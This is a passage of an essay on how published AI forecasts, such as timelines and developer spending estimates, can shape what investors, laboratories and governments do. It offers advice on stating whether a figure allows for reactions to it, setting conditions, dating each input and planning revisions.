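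The critics' evidence is strongest on how forecasts influence investors. Aschenbrenner's essay helped raise a large fund, but nobody has traced a laboratory's budget to a published timeline. *AI 2027* reached Vice President Vance, which supports Kokotajlo's side, but nobody has traced a law to it. Competition is real whether or not forecasts cause it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on tools for slowing down together.

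The dispute depends largely on who learns something new from a forecast. Laboratories know more about their own progress than outside forecasters do, so a published date probably changes their plans little. Governments and outside investors know less. This favours publishing, because only governments can make every company slow down at once. But a government may also learn from the forecast that it is behind a rival, and Vance's worry about a Chinese lead suggests that some officials would respond to a short timeline by hurrying.

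An investor can buy shares the day a forecast comes out, and a developer can order chips within months, but a law can take years. A forecast published a year before the event it predicts may therefore have most of its effect on spending before any legislature acts. Publishing earlier gives governments more time, though earlier forecasts are less certain. Forecasters who mainly want to prepare governments should probably describe measures that officials could take under existing law, and publish them with the forecast.

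### What to put in the forecast

The forecaster should state whether the published number allows for people's reactions to it. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether they are reading a private forecast of 60 or a self-consistent forecast of 80. If the reactions are too uncertain to estimate, the forecaster can publish the uncorrected number, label it as uncorrected, and add whether readers would probably push the outcome up or down.

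A forecast's effect on the outcome matters less over short periods. Boeken and colleagues note that some Covid-19 forecasters look only a short time ahead, before new public health measures can affect the numbers. A forecaster of AI spending can do the same by looking only two or three quarters ahead, because companies have already ordered most of what they will pay for in that time. Over several years, readers have time to react to the forecast.

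Conditional forecasts should cover reactions in both directions. Lifland and colleagues' condition rules out a deliberate slowdown, but a published date could also make companies speed up. A spending forecast might give separate figures for a cap on training runs, for current policy, and for a government programme to outspend China. Each figure needs a probability, and the forecaster should define the conditions precisely enough for a stranger to tell later which one applied.

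The forecaster should also date each input, because the publication date doesn't show how old the evidence is. A forecast published in December 2026 might use company guidance from October and a compute estimate from 2024. Dates also let readers see when several forecasts share a source. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people, including the AI Futures Project and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, changing their timelines in response to METR's report.

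Finally, the forecaster should say in advance what would cause a revision. The AI Futures Project tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter. A regular schedule helps because forecasters who publish only after dramatic news will mostly publish dramatic forecasts. The project published its November update between two scheduled ones because METR's estimate was so far from what the forecasters had expected. The estimate implied that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

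A complete statement can be quite short. With the invented numbers from the start and a response of 20 cents per dollar, it might read:

> Developers will spend $60 billion in 2028 if they ignore this forecast, and $65 billion if each extra dollar in it raises their budgets by 20 cents. There is a 10 percent chance that governments will cap training runs before 2028, in which case developers will spend $30 billion. These figures use company guidance published by 30 October 2026. The next revision is due in March 2027, or sooner if a government announces a cap or the four largest companies change their combined guidance by more than 10 percent.
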